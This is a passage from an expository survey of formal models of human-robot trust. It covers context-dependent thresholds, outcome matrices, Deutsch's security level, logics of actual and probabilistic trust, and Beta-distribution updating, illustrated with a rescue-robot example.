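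The same numbers show how much of the improvement comes from the action and how much from the context. Suppose the leader averages Robot A's scores over whatever she does not name, and then applies the three thresholds:

| What her trust in Robot A varies with | Clear air | Smoke | Wrong decisions out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | map | map | 2 |
| The action only | map | map | 2 |
| The context only | map, clear, carry | none | 1 |
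| Both | map, clear, carry | map | 0 |

Naming the action alone changes nothing here. Robot A's averages for mapping, clearing and carrying are about 0.73, 0.65 and 0.58, and only the average for mapping reaches its threshold. Naming the context alone corrects both mistakes but creates a new one. Robot A's average in smoke is 0.37, so the leader stops using it there even to map. The result depends on the numbers, and for a robot with good sensors and a weak gripper, the action would matter more than the smoke.

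The set also leaves out how far each trust value is above the threshold. In smoke, both robots have the same set, but Robot A's trust value only just reaches the threshold for mapping, so one bad report would empty its set. Robot B's value is 0.15 above it, which makes Robot B the better choice. A leader choosing between robots should therefore keep the trust values as well as the sets.

*A Trust Logic for the Varieties of Trust*, by Tagliaferri and Aldini, uses thresholds in a similar way in its contextual trust model. The model assigns trust values to propositions, such as "the robot will carry the casualty out", and each context sets the minimum value at which an agent trusts a proposition. The trust value comes from weighted pieces of information, with weights that add up to at most 1. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for a gripper that passed today's test, 0.3 for a full battery and 0.2 for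 clear air. The leader knows the gripper passed and the air is clear, but has not checked the battery. Her trust would be 1 if the battery is full and 0.7 if it is not.

Tagliaferri and Aldini let a cautious agent use the lowest of the possible values, an optimistic agent the highest and a neutral agent the average. Marsh's pessimists, optimists and realists use their memories in much the same way. The cautious, optimistic and neutral agents would have trust of 0.7, 1 and 0.85 respectively. With a threshold of 0.9, only the optimist trusts the robot to carry the casualty. If the battery is then found to be flat, the optimist's trust falls to 0.7, while the cautious agent's stays the same because it was already using the lowest value.

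The word "trusted" can be misleading, because an action can be in the trusted action set either because trust is high or because the trustor has little to lose by comparison. Only the separate values of trust and the threshold show which. In one of their examples, a man in a burning house has a worn rope and no other way out. They say that he will trust the rope whatever he knows about it, because the worst it can do is break his leg. It seems more accurate to say that his threshold is close to zero.

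### Three meanings of general trust

A model can give general trust a value in at least three ways, and they can disagree about the same robot.

A trust score that doesn't name the context can be an average across situations. The average depends on how often each situation occurs, so it changes when the work changes, even if the robot does not. Robot A's average is 0.65 if clear air and smoke are equally common, but about 0.88 if nine jobs out of ten are in clear air. A leader who applied that figure everywhere would send Robot A to clear rubble in smoke, where her trust in it is only 0.40.

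General trust can also be a starting estimate for a new situation, such as a flooded basement, and Marsh uses it this way. An estimate of 0.65 is a sensible first guess for Robot B, whose scores so far are all 0.65, but a poor one for Robot A, whose scores all differ from it by more than 0.1. The leader would do better to store the spread of the scores along with their average, and to be less confident in her guess about Robot A.

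Finally, it can mean trust in every context. The leader trusts both robots to map in clear air and in smoke, but trusts neither to do all three jobs in both. Tagliaferri and Aldini formalize this kind of trust as a case where an agent's knowledge is enough for trust whatever the context. Their example is someone who thinks a Buddhist monk would keep his word in any situation. Whether trust is general in this sense depends on which contexts are listed. If the leader adds the flooded basement and neither robot can swim, she no longer trusts either to map in every context, although she has learned nothing new about how they perform in clear air or smoke.

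A survey question such as "Do you trust this robot?" does not show which of these a respondent means. Someone who answers "no" may have low average trust in the robot, or high average trust but one situation in which she would never use it.

### Is a separate place for context necessary?

Kearns considers the objection that a detailed enough action, such as "driving in the city at night" or "carrying a casualty through smoke", already includes its context. He replies that the factors he calls context are facts about the trustor or beliefs she holds, and that it would be strange to describe an action as "driving while Kearns believes that the driver is inexperienced". He also says that a separate context is more compact and manageable.

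The first reply works only for context in his narrow sense. Smoke is not a belief, and it fits easily into the description of the action. The objector is right mathematically, because a table with three actions and two contexts holds the same six numbers as a list of six detailed actions. Authors also differ on what they call an action and what they call a context. In Tagliaferri and Aldini's model, "fixing cars" and "giving financial advice" are contexts, though most people would call them actions.

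The practical reply is stronger than Kearns makes it sound. In the table, the leader can see that smoke lowers Robot A's score for every job, and can expect it to lower the score for a job she has not tried. A list of six unrelated actions would not show that three of them have smoke in common. The division between action and context also matches what she can control, because she can give the robot a different job but can't choose the air in the corridor.

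A critic might complain instead that anything can count as context. Kearns answers that a context contains only certain kinds of facts and beliefs, and only those that make a difference to the trustor. But he accepts that the colour of the trustee's shirt belongs in the context if she cares about it. This is reasonable in a description of how people trust, since people are often irrational, but it gives an engineer little help in deciding which conditions a robot should measure. It also lets a modeller explain away any failed prediction by finding a new condition afterwards. An experimenter testing a model should therefore list the contexts before the trial starts.

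The remaining objection is that everyone already takes context into account, so a theory of trust doesn't need to name it separately. *The Topology of Communities of Trust* notes that when we lend someone a car, we take for granted that they can cope with local roads and motorways, with sun, rain and wind, and "perhaps even with snow and ice". Kearns replies with the example of asking someone to carry an ornate tea kettle to the dining room. He would trust her to do it in an empty room, but not with a crowd of small cousins racing about at knee height. In both cases the action is the same, he relies on her, and he doesn't doubt her goodwill, so defining trust by reliance and goodwill doesn't distinguish them.

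Kearns's story about the car is perhaps a better answer. He and his friend both assumed that a licence was enough, and neither noticed that the assumption applied only to the suburbs until the friend was facing oncoming traffic. Leaving the context unstated is harmless as long as both parties assume the same one. A person and a robot have less reason than two friends to expect that they will.

### The case for two-place trust

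Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton argue that trust is fundamentally a two-place relation, like love and friendship, and they reject the approach of adding places. Nobody loves a person *to do* something, and on their view the forms of trust with more places depend on an attitude to the person.

Faulkner, who also puts the attitude to the person first, points out that if the leader trusts someone, there must be something she trusts him to do, but trusting him to do one thing does not mean that she trusts him. He adds that a baby can trust his mother without any idea of what she has committed herself to doing, so an account of trust that requires such ideas excludes the baby. This is a good reason to think that people can trust without a task in mind, but it does not show that an adult's trust in a machine, or a robot's estimate of its operator's alertness, works in the same way.

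Much of the argument concerns distrust. D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust*, quotes Domenicucci and Holton: "We do not say that we distrust someone to do something." We simply distrust the person. Some philosophers do specify an action, however. Meena Krishnamurthy analyses Martin Luther King's distrust of white moderates as a confident belief that they would not, on their own, act as justice required. D'Cruz doubts that distrust always involves such a prediction, since a patient may distrust an inattentive doctor without expecting any particular mistake.

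Faulkner adds that when trust in a person disappears, distrust replaces it, as when you stop presuming that your partner is faithful. In three-place trust, he argues, a lack of trust may mean only that we do not rely on someone. We don't trust a car mechanic to deliver the post, but we don't distrust him either, because delivering the post is not his job. This contrast depends on treating three-place trust as a mixture of an attitude and an act of reliance. If trust is an attitude and reliance is a separate behaviour, as in most research on automation, a three-place attitude can also be positive, negative or absent.

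D'Cruz instead replies that losing trust need not lead to distrust, even between people. Suppose you learn that someone with an excellent record of reliability had no option but to be reliable. Her record is now poor evidence, and you may go back to having no opinion of her. He prefers the middle position of *Trust within Limits*, where you trust someone within a domain, and thinks distrust can be limited in the same way, but "less easily". If you distrust an electrician who offers to do your wiring, you may suspect that he does not know the limits of his competence, which gives you a reason to doubt him about the plumbing too. If you think he doesn't care what happens to you, your distrust will spread further.

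Distrust that spreads in this way is another reason for a model to give the manufacturer its own score, which needs only two places, one for the trustor and one for the manufacturer. A two-place attitude could explain why the leader gives Robot B the same score for everything, but not why her trust in Robot A to carry a casualty falls from 0.95 to 0.20 when the corridor fills with smoke.

Faulkner's most useful argument for modellers is about trustworthiness. A man with a foolish plan asks a friend for her car keys, trusting her to hand them over. She sees that no good will come of it and refuses. Refusing was the trustworthy thing to do, but she has failed to be trustworthy if that just means reliably doing what he trusted her to do. Faulkner concludes that when we simply trust someone, we expect her to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be.

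The same could happen in the damaged building. The leader orders the robot to carry a casualty out, and the robot stops because its sensors show a spinal injury. Under a model that records only whether the casualty came out, her trust in the robot would fall. She could rename the action "carry the casualty out unless moving him would injure him", but she would then need evidence of how well the robot recognises such injuries and would have to think of the exception before giving the order.

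## How do models represent what each side can do?

When the robot stops because of a spinal injury, the leader can judge its decision only if she knows what else it could have done and what would have followed. Some models contain this information because they include the actions open to each party, while a list of trust values does not. One family of models uses tables from game theory, which give a value to every combination of the parties' actions. The other uses logic to describe which actions are possible and what each brings about.

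### The outcome matrix

The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed interdependence theory, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to the pattern of rewards and costs they see in a situation. Its basic tool is the outcome matrix, a table that lists one party's actions down the side and the other's along the top, and shows what each party gets from every combination. The "situation structure" that the National Academies committee recommends is a table of this kind.

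Game theorists use the same tables, but they usually assume that each player wants the largest possible payoff, that everyone knows everyone's payoffs, and that the payoffs stay fixed. Interdependence theory makes none of these assumptions, so it suits a rescue, where the leader may not know what an outcome is worth to anyone else. However, she cannot then predict what the other party will do by working out the best move for a perfectly informed player.

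Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Recognizing Situations that Demand Trust*, reasoned that if a matrix can represent any interaction, there should be a test that separates the matrices that involve trust from those that do not. They define trust as the trustor's belief that the trustee will act in a way that reduces her risk, when she has put her outcomes at risk. Their example is the trust fall, a game in which one person leans backwards and another is supposed to catch her. The trustor's payoffs are:

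| | Trustee catches | Trustee does not catch |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor leans back | *a* = 6 | *b* = −6 |
| Trustor stays upright | *c* = 0 | *d* = 0 |

Wagner and Arkin give five conditions for trust:

1. The trustee does not act before the trustor, who therefore cannot know what the trustee will do.
2. If the trustor takes the trusting action, her outcome depends on the trustee: *a* − *b* is greater than some constant ε₁.
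3. If she does not, her outcome hardly depends on the trustee: the difference between *c* and *d* is less than some constant ε₂.
4. She does best if she trusts and the trustee comes through, and worst if she trusts and the trustee lets her down: *a* is greater than both *c* and *d*, and both are greater than *b*.
5. She believes, with a high enough probability, that the trustee will come through.

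The fifth condition is about the trustor's opinion of the trustee. The other four describe the situation, and the algorithm checks them in order and answers "no" as soon as one fails. Wagner and Arkin ran it on five standard situations from an atlas compiled by Kelley and colleagues, with both constants set arbitrarily at 6:

| Situation | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Conditions that fail | Demands trust? |
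|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 13 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | No |
| Competitive | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 2, 3, 4 | No |
| Trust | 12 | 0 | 8 | 4 | none | Yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 8 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 3, 4 | No |
| Chicken | 12 | 0 | 8 | 4 | none | Yes |

In the cooperative situation, the trustor gets at least 6 whatever she does, so the trusting action risks nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both of her actions put her at risk from the other player. Wagner and Arkin suggest that this may be a separate kind of trust, "forced trust", in which every available action is risky. They also write, mistakenly, that the Prisoner's Dilemma would require ordinary trust if *a* rose from 8 to 9 and the constants changed to 8 and 9. Even then, *a* would be less than *c* (12), so condition 4 would fail. Condition 4 fails in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because exploiting a cooperative partner always yields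 a higher payoff than cooperating with him.

The result is also odd for Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. With these payoffs, the "trusting" action is to keep driving. The algorithm uses only the trustor's four payoffs, which are the same as in the Trust situation, so it gives the same result whether the trustor is relying on a partner to help or on an opponent to swerve out of fear.

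The constants cause a more practical problem. If we double every payoff in the Trust situation, as we would by counting in 50-cent coins instead of dollars, *c* and *d* become 16 and 8. Because these differ by more than 6, the algorithm no longer classifies the situation as demanding trust. A designer could avoid this by defining the constants as fractions of the difference between the best and worst payoffs.

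### Do people see trust in the same places?

Wagner and Arkin compared the algorithm's answers only with their own intuitions. In *Towards Robots that Trust*, Wagner and Robinette (2015) recruited 128 people online. Each person read twelve short stories about Alice and Bob and judged whether one character's decision showed trust in the other. In pilot studies, words such as "invest" and "hire" had led people to see trust regardless of the payoffs, so the final stories used vaguer phrases such as "perform an action".

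| Story | Verdict of the conditions | Answers that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the situational conditions | Trust | 92.8% |
| All outcomes are equal | No trust | 83.3% |
| Only the trustor's action matters, and the trusting one pays more | No trust | 78.1% |
| Only the trustor's action matters, and the other one pays more | No trust | 63.3% |
| Only the trustee's action matters, and good performance pays the trustor more | No trust | 35.9% |
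| Only the trustee's action matters, and bad performance pays the trustor more | No trust | 69.5% |
| The trusting action pays best if the trustee lets the trustor down | No trust | 62.0% |

Across all 1,536 answers, people agreed with the conditions 77.4 per cent of the time. The correlation was 0.592, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In a follow-up experiment, people had to find their own way out of a simulated maze and could use a robot guide. Walls hid the exit in one version. In the other, the exit was straight ahead and the guide made no difference. The correlation in this experiment was 0.406.

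The 35.9 per cent is the most informative result. In those stories, the outcome depended entirely on how well the trustee performed, whatever the trustor chose. The conditions exclude trust here because the trustor has no safe alternative, but nearly two-thirds of the answers said that she trusted him. A typical comment was that she relied on Bob to do well whatever she did. A casualty pinned under a beam, who can only wait for the robot, is in the same position. He probably has more at stake than anyone else in the building, but a robot that used the conditions to identify who trusts it would leave him out.

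### When trusting pays

The conditions show whether a situation calls for trust, but not whether the trustor should go ahead. Abbass and colleagues describe a trust game that can answer this once she has an estimate of the trustee's conduct. The first number in each pair is the trustor's payoff and the second is the trustee's:

| | Trustee honours trust | Trustee betrays trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor trusts | *G*, *Z* | −*R*, *W* |
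| Trustor does not trust | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The trustor's temptation to trust is *G*, which is positive. The trustee's temptation to betray her is *W* − *Z*, and *W* is greater than *Z*, so the trustee is always tempted. A modeller can set these two temptations separately, whereas in an earlier version of the game a single number determined both.

Abbass and colleagues do not derive a threshold, but the rescue leader's rule supplies one, with *R* as the loss. If *p* is the probability that the trustee honours trust, trusting pays when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which means

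*p* > *R*/(*G* + *R*)

With *G* = 2 and *R* = 6, the threshold is 6/8, or 0.75. This is the same threshold as when the leader stood to gain 1 or lose 3, because only the ratio of loss to gain matters.

The game adds the trustee's side to that rule. A trustee who plays once and cares only about his own payoff will betray her, since *W* is greater than *Z*. If she knows this, *p* is zero and she should never trust him, however large *G* is. She must therefore base her estimate of *p* on something outside the table, such as his character, a penalty for betrayal or the prospect of meeting again.

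The prospect of further rounds can give a trustee reason to honour trust. Suppose she gets *Z* = 1 each time she honours it and *W* = 2.5 if she betrays it, and the trustor never trusts again after a betrayal. If the chance of another round is always δ, she can expect a total of *Z*/(1 − δ) from always honouring trust, compared with *W* from betraying it immediately. Honouring trust pays at least as well when δ is 0.6 or more. Wagner and Arkin cite an experiment by King-Casas and colleagues in which pairs of people played ten rounds of an investment game. The best predictor of a change in trust was how well the partner had reciprocated so far, with a correlation of 0.56 for investors and 0.31 for the people they invested with.

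The meaning of *Z* and *W* is less clear for a machine. If the robot learns to maximise a reward, the reward function supplies them. If it runs a fixed program, the leader can ignore the robot's side of the table and treat *p* as the probability that the robot will succeed.

Abbass and colleagues call the game a social dilemma when *G* + *Z* is greater than *W*. This is stricter than necessary if the aim is to identify games where betrayal lowers the pair's total payoff. Betrayal gives the pair a total of *W* − *R*, so with *G* = 2, *Z* = 1, *W* = 4 and *R* = 6, their total falls from 3 to −2, but the game does not count as a dilemma.

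### Deutsch's margin of security

Morton Deutsch had put forward a similar rule long before. As Marsh recounts, Deutsch said in 1962 that a person faces a choice about trust when she could take an uncertain path with a good or a bad result, when the result depends on somebody else, and when the bad result would be worse than the good one is good. He then proposed that she takes the path if

*Va*⁺ × *SP*⁺ > *Va*⁻ × *SP*⁻ + *K*

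*Va*⁺ and *Va*⁻ are the sizes of the good and bad results, and *SP*⁺ and *SP*⁻ are the probabilities she gives them. *K* is a constant that Deutsch called her "security level", and it differs from person to person. In the notation of the trust game this becomes *pG* > (1 − *p*)*R* + *K*, or

*p* > (*R* + *K*)/(*G* + *R*)

If *K* is zero, this is the threshold we already have. If *G* = 2 and *R* = 6, raising *K* from 0 to 0.4 raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80. With *K* = 2, the leader would need a probability above 1 and so would never send the robot. Two leaders who agree about the robot and the stakes can therefore decide differently if their values of *K* differ.

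Because *K* is an amount and not a percentage, it matters less as the stakes grow. With a gain of 20 and a loss of 60, a *K* of 0.4 raises the threshold only from 0.75 to 0.755. A fixed security level would make a leader cautious about small risks but barely affect her decision when the possible loss is disastrous. Letting *K* grow with the possible loss would be more realistic.

*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes the trustor's caution differently. It multiplies the probability of betrayal by how much worse off she would be if betrayed than if her trust were honoured, and compares the result with θ, which represents her aversion to risk. In the trust game that difference is *G* + *R*, so if θ is the most risk she will accept, she trusts when (*G* + *R*)(1 − *p*) is less than θ. This is the same as Deutsch's rule if θ equals *G* − *K*.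 An experimenter who knew the payoffs therefore could not use people's choices to tell the two models apart, unless the models made different assumptions about how *K* and θ vary.

Marsh thinks Deutsch is too strict in requiring the possible harm to exceed the possible benefit. If a successful evacuation is worth 6 and a failed one is worth −2, the threshold is only 0.25, and Deutsch would not count sending the robot as a choice about trust, even though the leader is relying on it and has something to lose.

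Deutsch also saw that people take the uncertain path for many reasons. He used the story of a suitor whom a king throws into a pit with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a lady. The princess who loves him points to a door, and he opens it at once. He may be confident that she wants him to live, but he may also act out of despair, since staying in the pit means certain death, or to avoid the shame of looking like a coward. Deutsch listed nine such motives and concentrated on confidence. An observer who sees only the suitor's choice cannot infer his *p*. Wagner and Arkin call the case of despair forced trust.

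### Getting the payoffs wrong

An experiment by Wagner and colleagues shows that a modeller can easily misread the table people have in mind. They paid online participants about $2 to get through a simulated maze, with a bonus of up to $1 for speed, and offered them a robot guide. They expected people to stop following the robot after it had guided them badly. Participants reported losing trust in it, but they tended to follow it again in the second round.

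Another version had no bonus, and participants learned that their character would survive only if it found the exit in time. They were 15.1 per cent less likely to follow the robot in the first round than participants in the bonus version. After one failure, decisions to follow it fell by 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the bonus version, and roughly matched the trust participants reported.

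Wagner and colleagues conclude from participants' comments that people who distrusted the robot kept using it because they thought it was better than no guide at all. In other words, refusing the guide did not feel like a safe option. If we write *c* for the payoff from going alone, trusting pays when

*p* > (*c* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*)

Suppose a participant earns the full $1 if the robot guides him well and nothing if it guides him badly, and he expects to earn $0.60 on his own. He should follow the robot only if he thinks the chance that it will guide him well is above 60 per cent. If he expects to get lost on his own and earn only $0.20, a chance just over 20 per cent is enough, so he can sensibly follow a robot that he thinks will probably guide him badly. The formula also covers the rescue leader who has no good alternative, a case for which Marsh's cooperation threshold has no separate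 term.

Robinette, Wagner and Howard propose representing each influence on an evacuee's decision as a separate outcome matrix, adding the matrices together with weights, and using internet surveys to set the weights. Surveys are an easy way to get the weights, but people behaved differently when the same maze was presented as a pretend emergency, and their behaviour may change again in a real one. When the Georgia Tech researchers filled a real hallway with smoke, volunteers followed a robot that had just performed badly.

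### Actual trust

A payoff table has a column for "honours trust", but it does not describe how the trustee would honour trust or whether it can do so now. Suppose an autonomous delivery vehicle has completed every delivery so far but will not complete the next one because its battery is almost flat. *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to distinguish "typical trust", which relies on past performance, from "actual trust", which depends on what the trustee can and will do now. The trustor has actual trust if she can verify that the trustee has the ability, knowledge and intention to complete the task.

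The model lists every agent's possible states and actions, with rules for which actions an agent may take in each state and what happens when all the agents act at once. It treats the environment as another agent, so blocking a corridor can be one of the environment's actions. An agent knows something if it is true in every state of the world that the agent cannot distinguish from the real one.

Agent *i* trusts a group to bring about a result if, in every state that *i* cannot rule out, every member of the group has declared the result as an intention and the group has a joint action that produces it at the next step whatever everyone else does. In this model, members announce their intentions publicly and do not change them.

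Because trust in a group requires its members to share intentions, a leader can trust some members of a team without trusting the whole team. Suppose two robots can hold a fire door open and both intend to, but a third intends to shut it. The leader trusts the pair to keep the door open, but not the group of three.

The treatment of knowledge is weaker than it first appears. Suppose a survivor is behind one of two doors and the robot has enough power to open only one. Whichever door it is, the robot has an action that reaches the survivor, so the definition counts it as able, even though it does not know which action that is. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in their model knows only that some suitable strategy exists. They leave for other work the stronger requirement that the agent know which strategy is suitable, which is the requirement that matters for a rescue.

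In Akintunde and colleagues' main example, a sender transmits a single bit to a receiver over an unreliable channel and waits for an acknowledgement. They conclude that the sender trusts the receiver to bring the acknowledgement about, because a receiver that has the bit can always send one. But at the start the bit has not arrived, and the sender cannot rule this out. A receiver without the bit cannot get an acknowledgement to the sender in one step, which is all the definition allows. Even after the bit arrives, the sender does not know this until the acknowledgement comes. Under the definition as written, the sender therefore never trusts the receiver before the acknowledgement arrives. The example needs plans of several steps, which Akintunde and colleagues mention as an extension.

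The requirement that an agent succeed no matter what anyone else does is also very strict, as it was in Herzig's logic. A robot that gets through the corridor 99 times out of 100 does not meet it if the environment could block the robot.

### One delivery in three layers

*Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, 2023) shows how an engineer might build up such a definition gradually. It uses Event-B, a method for designing systems in layers and proving that each layer respects the rules of the layers above it. An Event-B model has variables, events that change them, "guards" that must be true before an event can happen, and "invariants" that must remain true after every event.

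The event being modeled is a user coming to trust a vehicle to deliver 5 kg of groceries. In the top layer, this event can happen only if the delivery is on the list of tasks the vehicle can do. The next layer adds a guard requiring the user to be fully aware of the vehicle's abilities. The last layer adds a guard requiring the vehicle to be committed to this delivery, since a vehicle with a full battery may already be on its way somewhere else. The model uses a public commitment instead of a private intention because giving everyone access to an agent's intentions would conflict with privacy and good software design.

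Four imaginary vehicles show what each layer does:

| Vehicle | Able to deliver | User knows this | Committed to deliver | Last layer at which the user trusts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | commitment |
| B | yes | yes | no | knowledge |
| C | yes | no | no | ability |
| D | no | no | no | none |

Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah also set two invariants. No agent trusts itself with a task, and for every user and task, at least one vehicle or group of vehicles can do the task. The software tool Rodin proved automatically that the trust event preserves both invariants.

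These proofs establish only that the model never breaks its own rules, so vehicle A could still fail to arrive. The model takes the list of tasks each vehicle can do as given, so someone still has to check the battery and update the list. The second invariant would also be hard to keep in practice. If an engineer added an event for a battery running flat, the proof would fail in the case where the last working vehicle loses power, which is when a user most needs to know whom to trust.

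A model does not have to ban self-trust, and the one by Akintunde and colleagues allows it. Their version is more useful to a rescue leader deciding whether to clear a doorway herself or leave it to the robot, because she needs to compare her trust in the robot with her trust in herself.

### Degrees of competence and willingness

Both of these models give a yes or no answer. Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, developed a logic in which trust has degrees. Actions have probabilistic outcomes, and agents see only part of the world's state, so each agent assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. Agents also have goals and intentions, which can change. Following Castelfranchi and Falcone, the logic separates competence trust, the belief that someone can do a task, from disposition trust, the belief that they are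 willing to do it.

Huang and Kwiatkowska calculate a lower limit for competence trust from the trustee's chance of success under the best intention available to it. For disposition trust, they use its chance under the worst intention it might actually adopt. They calculate each chance for every state the trustor thinks possible, then average the results, weighted by her beliefs.

Suppose the leader is 80 per cent sure that the robot's gripper is sound. The robot may put the casualty first or put saving its battery first, and its (invented) chances of bringing him out are:

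| | Gripper sound (0.8) | Gripper damaged (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the casualty first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Puts the battery first | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.26 |

Her competence trust is at least 0.82 and her disposition trust is at least 0.26. With a threshold of 0.75, she can trust that the robot is able to do the job, but not that it will. A better gripper would help little. If the designers prevented the robot from putting its battery first, her disposition trust would also rise to 0.82.

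Using the worst case is very cautious, because the figure stays at 0.26 whether the leader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance or a 1 per cent chance that the robot will put its battery first. The logic has a separate belief operator for ordinary averages, which would often suit her better. For a statement that competence trust is *at most* some value, the rule also switches from the best intention to the worst. Her competence trust in this robot is therefore both at least 0.8 and at most 0.3, which would confuse a programmer who expected a single number.

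Huang and Kwiatkowska illustrate the logic with an investment game. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice gives Bob her money, he can turn the $15 into $40, then either split it equally or keep it all. Standard economic reasoning predicts that she will keep her $10, but most people who play such games invest. One earlier solution changes Bob's payoffs, adding 5 if he shares and subtracting 20 if he does not, which makes sharing his better option. Huang and Kwiatkowska instead let Alice invest if her disposition trust that Bob will share is at least 0.7, and let that trust rise or fall with his behavior.

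The threshold of 0.7 is an example, not a calculated value. Alice could gain or lose $10, so the trust game gives a threshold of 0.5. Under Deutsch's rule, a threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a security level of $4. The logic can check whether Alice's trust reaches the threshold, but she needs payoffs to set the threshold.

The logic also defines two forms of dependence. Alice depends strongly on Bob if she trusts his willingness to do a task and does not believe the task will get done otherwise. She depends weakly on him if relying on him is merely better than doing nothing.

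### What the answers cost to compute

A machine that checks statements about trust, either in advance or while it is working, needs an algorithm that finishes in time. Huang and Kwiatkowska prove that no algorithm can check every statement in their full logic, even if the statements concern only one agent's beliefs, because beliefs depend on the agent's whole history of observations and the number of possible histories has no limit.

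They then describe three restricted versions that an algorithm can check:

- One covers only a fixed number of future steps. The known method may take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.
- Another allows statements about the unlimited future, but only one agent's beliefs and trust, and no beliefs about beliefs. Checking it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and such problems may still take an impractical amount of time.
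- The last can be checked in polynomial time, which usually means reasonably fast. It limits trust to certainty, meaning a probability of 1, and covers only tasks that stay done once they are done.

The version that takes the least computation therefore leaves out degrees of trust, which the logic was built to represent. A designer who needs to know whether trust exceeds 0.75 must either look only a few steps ahead or accept a much longer calculation.

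Actual trust is easier to check, but still hard. The underlying problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, and nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case. The models also grow quickly, since ten robots with ten states each have ten billion combinations of states. Akintunde and colleagues say existing tools can check actual trust, but they leave a practical test for future work.

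### What a modeller has to know

A game needs only a small table, but someone has to fill it in, and the maze experiment shows that people may be acting on a different table. Two columns may also be too few. The robot that stops because of a spinal injury has neither carried out the order nor let the casualty down. If the table has no column for "stop and report", the modeller must count stopping as either loyalty or betrayal before anyone knows whether it was wise.

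The logical models don't need payoffs, but they need a complete list of actions and a correct description of what each one does. Suppose an engineer models the robot as able to lift, carry and lower a casualty, and proves that it will always keep his neck brace on. If the real robot can also drag him by the collar, the proof does not cover dragging. This problem is much worse for AI agents whose possible actions nobody can list.

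Checking what an agent can do now still requires evidence from the past. The engineer knows that 20 per cent of a battery is enough to carry someone down a corridor because she has tested it or has records of earlier trips. Akintunde and colleagues suggest using an agent's record to narrow the choice of trustees and then verifying what each can do now, but the verification also relies partly on that record.

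The two families of models complement each other. Suppose carrying a casualty needs 20 per cent of the battery and the robot has 15 per cent. A model of its actions removes carrying from its action set, however good its record and however valuable the rescue. The robot can still map and clear rubble, and the leader can use the gains and losses from each job to set a threshold probability of success. She then needs to estimate how likely the robot is to do each job properly, which depends on its willingness as well as its ability. If it clears rubble safely 95 per cent of the time when it tries, but abandons the job for a higher-priority order 30 per cent of the time, her estimate should be about 0.67. If her threshold is 0.7, she should not leave the rubble to the robot until she has settled whose orders come first.

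## Does trust earned in one task carry over to another?

To decide whether to leave the rubble to her robot, the leader has to estimate how likely the robot is to clear it safely. She may never have seen the robot remove rubble, or only in clear air. If she can judge it partly by its record at other jobs, she can begin with a reasonable guess, but otherwise she has no basis for an estimate for any new job. Researchers have studied this problem by showing people a robot doing one task and asking how much they trust it with another.

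### A separate probability for each context

One early model gives every context its own probability. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe it in their summary of *Trust in decision aids*, a 1998 paper by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman. Trust in this model is the probability that a system's action is correct, given the system and the situation:

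*P*(correct | system, context)

Cohen and colleagues used the model to explain why people reject good advice from software or accept bad advice. They argue that people fail to understand the conditions in which the software does well or badly, so their trust is wrong in some situations rather than consistently too high or too low.

If the leader undertrusts a route-planning program in clear air and overtrusts it in smoke, training that raised her trust in all conditions would correct the first error but worsen the second. She needs to learn how smoke affects the program's performance.

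### Counting successes and failures

The definition does not tell her how to estimate these probabilities from a handful of trials. A common method uses the Beta distribution, which describes an uncertain probability with two numbers, α and β. They work like counts of successes and failures, and the estimate is

α/(α + β)

If the leader has no evidence, she can set α and β to 1, which gives an even prior of 0.5. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. If the robot succeeds 8 times and fails twice in clear air, α is 9, β is 3 and her trust is 9/12, or 0.75.

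The two numbers also show how much evidence she has. A stranger with counts of 1 and 1 and a familiar partner with counts of 50 and 50 both get 0.5, but one more failure lowers the stranger's value to 0.33 and the partner's only to 0.495. She could not distinguish the two using Marsh's single trust value.

The robot then goes into smoke and fails twice. If the leader pools all her evidence, she has 8 successes and 4 failures, and her trust in the robot is 9/14, or 0.64. If she counts smoke separately, she has no successes and 2 failures there, and her trust in the robot in smoke is 1/4, or 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the job stays in the robot's trusted action set in smoke only if she pools the evidence.

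She could also count evidence from the other context at a discount. In the middle row below, each trial in clear air counts as half a trial in smoke, and the other way round:

| How she treats the other context | Trust in smoke before any trial there | Trust in smoke after two failures there | Trust in clear air after those failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Counts it at half weight | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
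| Counts it in full | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Which row is best depends on why the robot failed in smoke. She can use those failures to predict how it will perform in clear air if the cause was a low battery, but not if the smoke blocked its camera.

If the robot really is worse in smoke, an estimate that pools all contexts will settle at an average across them, and more evidence will not correct it. Separate counts for each context give unreliable estimates at first, but these become accurate as evidence accumulates.

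### How well counting predicts people's trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used Beta updating to predict the trust people would report, rather than the trust they ought to have. A success adds *w*ˢ to α, and a failure adds a different weight, *w*ᶠ, to β. Earlier studies had found that failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and the fitted weights were mostly consistent with this.

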